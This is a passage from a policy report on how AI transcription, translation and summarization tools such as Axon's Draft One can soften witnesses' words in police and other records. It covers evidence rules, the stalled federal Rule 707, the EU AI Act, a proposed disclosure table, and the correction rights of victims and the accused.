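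The guide also shows why a first draft can mislead readers about who softened a statement. As of May 2026, Draft One supported only English. Axon advises officers who speak another language to translate aloud at the scene so that the camera records the English. If the officer says, "She's telling me he threatened her," the software works from that sentence, and the neighbor's own words remain only in the Spanish audio.

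Officers can also type or dictate extra details before the software writes the first draft. Axon logs that they did so but doesn't store what they typed or said. California defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but a mild phrase in that draft may have come from the officer's notes.

Draft One's separate dictation feature connects to Microsoft's Azure speech service, which masks profanity unless the developer turns masking off. Departments should ask Axon which setting it uses.

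When California passed its law, EFF pointed out that Draft One didn't keep first drafts, so either Axon would have to change the product or departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon's guide now lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests the company has responded. But narratives written in Axon Evidence, one of the programs in which officers use Draft One, still disappear when the officer closes the browser tab. A California department should therefore try to retrieve a few first drafts before a court asks for one.

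### Recordings, transcripts and summaries in court

American evidence law has long preferred a recording to an account of it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 1002, a party must normally produce a recording to prove what it contains. Judges often let jurors follow a transcript while they listen but tell them that the recording is the evidence, so a masked or mistaken word in the transcript does limited harm, as in *Smith*.

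Rule 1004 limits this protection by allowing other evidence of a recording's contents if the recording no longer exists and the party offering the transcript didn't destroy it in bad faith. If an agency routinely deletes audio, a transcript made as a working aid can therefore become the best remaining evidence.

When a recording is in a foreign language, judges commonly tell jurors to rely on the English translation, even if they speak the original language, so that everyone considers the same evidence. A Spanish-speaking juror who heard *sudaca* on the recording would have to accept "South American" if that was the translation in evidence. A lawyer has to challenge the translation before it is admitted, which is possible only if somebody has compared it with the Spanish.

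Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary to prove the content of recordings too long for the court to examine conveniently. The other side must have a chance to examine the originals. The summary doesn't have to quote anything, but a lawyer can object that it is inaccurate. Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist on any other part that the court should in fairness consider with it. This would help a defendant like the one in *Watts* if a prosecutor quoted his threat to shoot the President but left out the "if".

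These rules work well for a lawyer who has the recording and time to listen to it. They help much less when a suspect pleads guilty after reading a summary, or when a prosecutor drops a victim's case because the file contains no threat.

### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

Since 2023, a committee of judges and lawyers has been considering whether AI evidence needs its own federal rule. Proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if a person would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. In May 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward, as its chair explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

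It revised the draft instead. Under the new version, a party would have to show that the AI evidence would help the court, was based on sufficient facts and came from reliable methods reliably applied. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Rule 707 is not law as of December 2026. In June the committee's parent body sent it back for further study, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

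The proposed rule has drawn substantial objections. Proskauer reports fears that it would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. The Justice Department thought existing rules were enough. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

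The rule would probably do little about softening. An AI translation offered without an interpreter might fall under it, because translating takes expertise. But an ordinary summary of what a witness said usually isn't expert evidence, so "he was verbally aggressive" might not have to meet the rule's standard. Even if a party had to prove that a tool was reliable, a low word error rate might be enough.

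Commentators also disagree about whether the older hearsay rule could fill the gap. Furman thinks it probably does not apply, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin has written an article whose title refers to a "hearsay solution". In the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that most existing rules are adequate but that none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. An officer who testified from an AI summary of Lucía's interview would raise a less dramatic form of the same problem, because the summary's wording could be mistaken for the officer's own memory.

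Canada may produce a text sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the wording in November 2026.

### Court guidance and the EU AI Act

Guidance for courts and public services mostly calls for human review. Under a 2025 California court rule, courts that let staff use generative AI must adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require disclosure when material the court gives the public consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who edits part of an AI summary may not need to label it.

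Britain's guidance on AI-written care plans and its plans for AI court transcripts also rely on checking for errors, but neither includes an instruction to look for missing or milder words. The Australian tribunal rule that witness evidence must be in the witness's own words comes closer to addressing this problem because it concerns wording.

The EU's AI Act sorts tools mainly by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps police evaluate the reliability of evidence, helps officials examine asylum applications, or helps judges research and interpret facts and law. It also includes AI used in some employment decisions, such as dismissal. Transcription isn't on the list. Suppliers can claim an exemption for a listed use if the tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A company selling an asylum summarizer might claim this exemption,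 but its argument would be weak if officials decided claims without reading the full transcript.

EU rules require developers of high-risk systems to provide for logging and human oversight and to state how accurate the system is. Developers could meet the accuracy requirement without measuring how many threats the output preserves. Organizations that use the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a case that takes two years to reach trial. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027.

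### A disclosure that would reveal softening

A useful disclosure has to tell readers what the software did to the words and how they can check. Here is an invented example for a summary of Lucía's interview:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools and versions | Transcriber 3.1, Translator 2.0, Summarizer 5.4 |
| Filter settings | Profanity masking off. Violence filter on in the summarizer |
| Type of record | Summary. Words in quotation marks are exact; the rest is paraphrase |
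| Original language | English, except for the threat, which is in Spanish. Software translated it and no interpreter has checked it |
| Refused or withheld | The violence filter blocked 09:10–09:25. The officer transcribed that passage by hand |
| Checked against the source | Officer Hall played 08:50–10:00 on March 3. Nobody has checked the other 21 minutes |
| Source recording | Camera file 0418, police evidence system, kept until the case and any appeals end |

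The entry about checking may be the most valuable. A signature under a whole report suggests that the officer checked all of it, whereas this entry shows a prosecutor that someone still needs to listen to most of the interview. It will embarrass some officers, but it is honest and lets a supervisor decide whether 70 seconds was enough.

Software can automatically fill in most of the other items, including its version, its settings and whether a filter blocked anything. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), a guide for police leaders, suggests using the early state laws to shape vendor contracts before other states pass their own. A department could likewise make automatic disclosure a condition of purchase.

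The disclosure should appear in the text of the record. Officers often copy AI drafts from one system into another, and a notice stored only in the first system would not be copied with them.

An entry of "None" for withheld material would mean only that no filter reported blocking anything. The model could still have turned "I'll kill you" into "he warned her" without recording a change. This is another reason for the summary itself to quote each threat and link to its place in the recording. With only the disclosure, readers would know that a problem was possible but would have to search a 22-minute interview for it.

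### Correcting a record

People can correct an error only if they see it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a doctor told legislators that an AI tool had described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. A patient who never read that note would not know to challenge it.

American health privacy rules let patients ask a provider to amend their records. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient may then add a statement of disagreement. American crime victims have no equally general right to request changes to police reports and often depend on the department's policy.

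European data protection law gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data and complete data that is incomplete. The right to completion matters when a summary softens a report, because "verbally aggressive" may be accurate and still leave out a threat. Under the EU's separate law on police data, the right to correction shouldn't change the content of witness testimony. This is sensible, since a witness who regrets an answer shouldn't be able to erase it. But correcting a transcript that has "call" where the witness said "kill" restores the testimony.

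Under a fair procedure, Lucía would hear or read each quoted threat in Spanish as well as English before signing anything, and could ask the officer to replay the recording. If she found an error later, the agency would add a dated correction and keep the old version, so that nobody could accuse her of secretly changing her story. It would also send the correction to everyone who had received the original, because the prosecutor might otherwise still be working from the version that omits the threat.

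The neighbor should also receive the exact words he is alleged to have said, and his lawyer should be able to compare them with the recording and any AI drafts. He could ask for a correction where the text differs from the audio, but not because he disputes what Lucía told the officer; that denial belongs in his own statement. If the two sides hear different words on the recording, someone who didn't prepare the transcript should listen to it. If doubt remains, the record should show both readings.

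Giving the accused access to the recording can endanger a victim, because it may contain a new address or the name of a child's school. The agency would have to remove such details before handing over a copy, without cutting the recorded threat.

### What police, vendors and employers object to

The police association that opposed California's bill worried most about stigma. It argued that a label could make an officer's report seem less reliable even if AI had corrected only the grammar, and that defense lawyers would exploit this. That criticism is fair if the label uses the same wording for every use of AI. A more specific disclosure could help the officer, because "AI corrected spelling only" gives a lawyer much less to attack than "written either fully or in part".

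The association also complained about the cost of storing drafts and maintaining logs. Storing the text is cheap, since an 800-word draft is about five kilobytes and 100,000 would fit in half a gigabyte. The main cost is staff time, because someone has to find, redact and disclose the drafts, as Hertfordshire's police discovered. The public defenders who sponsored the bill replied that Draft One already had everything the law required and that departments needed only to adjust its settings, but this was too optimistic about the first drafts.

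Officers also worried that an honest mistake in the paperwork could look like misconduct. Utah's failed bill would have partly addressed this by stating that a breach of its rules didn't by itself keep evidence out of court. Such a clause prevents a case from failing because of a missing label, but it also gives departments less reason to comply, so supervisors would need to check some reports themselves.

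Axon also deleted drafts to prevent extra copies, which is a better reason than avoiding "disclosure headaches". One of its managers said in a roundtable about Draft One that customers wouldn't have to worry about "extra copies floating around", and the company's guide says it wants to keep reports from being stored outside the department's own records system. Stray copies of an abuse victim's account are a real danger, but the department can avoid them by saving the first draft in its own system and deleting the vendor's copy.

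California bars vendors from selling the data or using it for their own purposes, but lets them access it for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". A vendor may need recordings of shouting and slurs to fix the errors its software makes on them. But the law doesn't require anyone to ask Lucía, who might object to engineers listening to a recording of such a distressing morning.

Employers object that detailed transcripts and notices give the other side material for a lawsuit, and they are right. An entry reading "nobody checked this" would be awkward to explain to a tribunal. But the employer can avoid that by having someone listen to the relevant part of the recording, which costs far less than defending a dismissal based on words nobody said.

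Consent is harder to arrange outside policing. Some American states, including California, generally require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. An employee may refuse, or a patient may speak more freely without being recorded. The interviewer can then write down each reported threat by hand, read it back and ask whether the wording is correct. The written record should state that no recording exists.

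Patients who agree to be recorded may not want a clinic to keep the recording for years. A good compromise is to keep the full audio for a few weeks, long enough for the patient to read the note and ask for corrections, and then keep only the passages she and the clinician have chosen. This is better than having software save the passages in which she describes threats or abuse and deleting the rest right away. Immediate deletion would protect some of her privacy, but if the software missed a whispered threat, the clinic would delete the only evidence of it.
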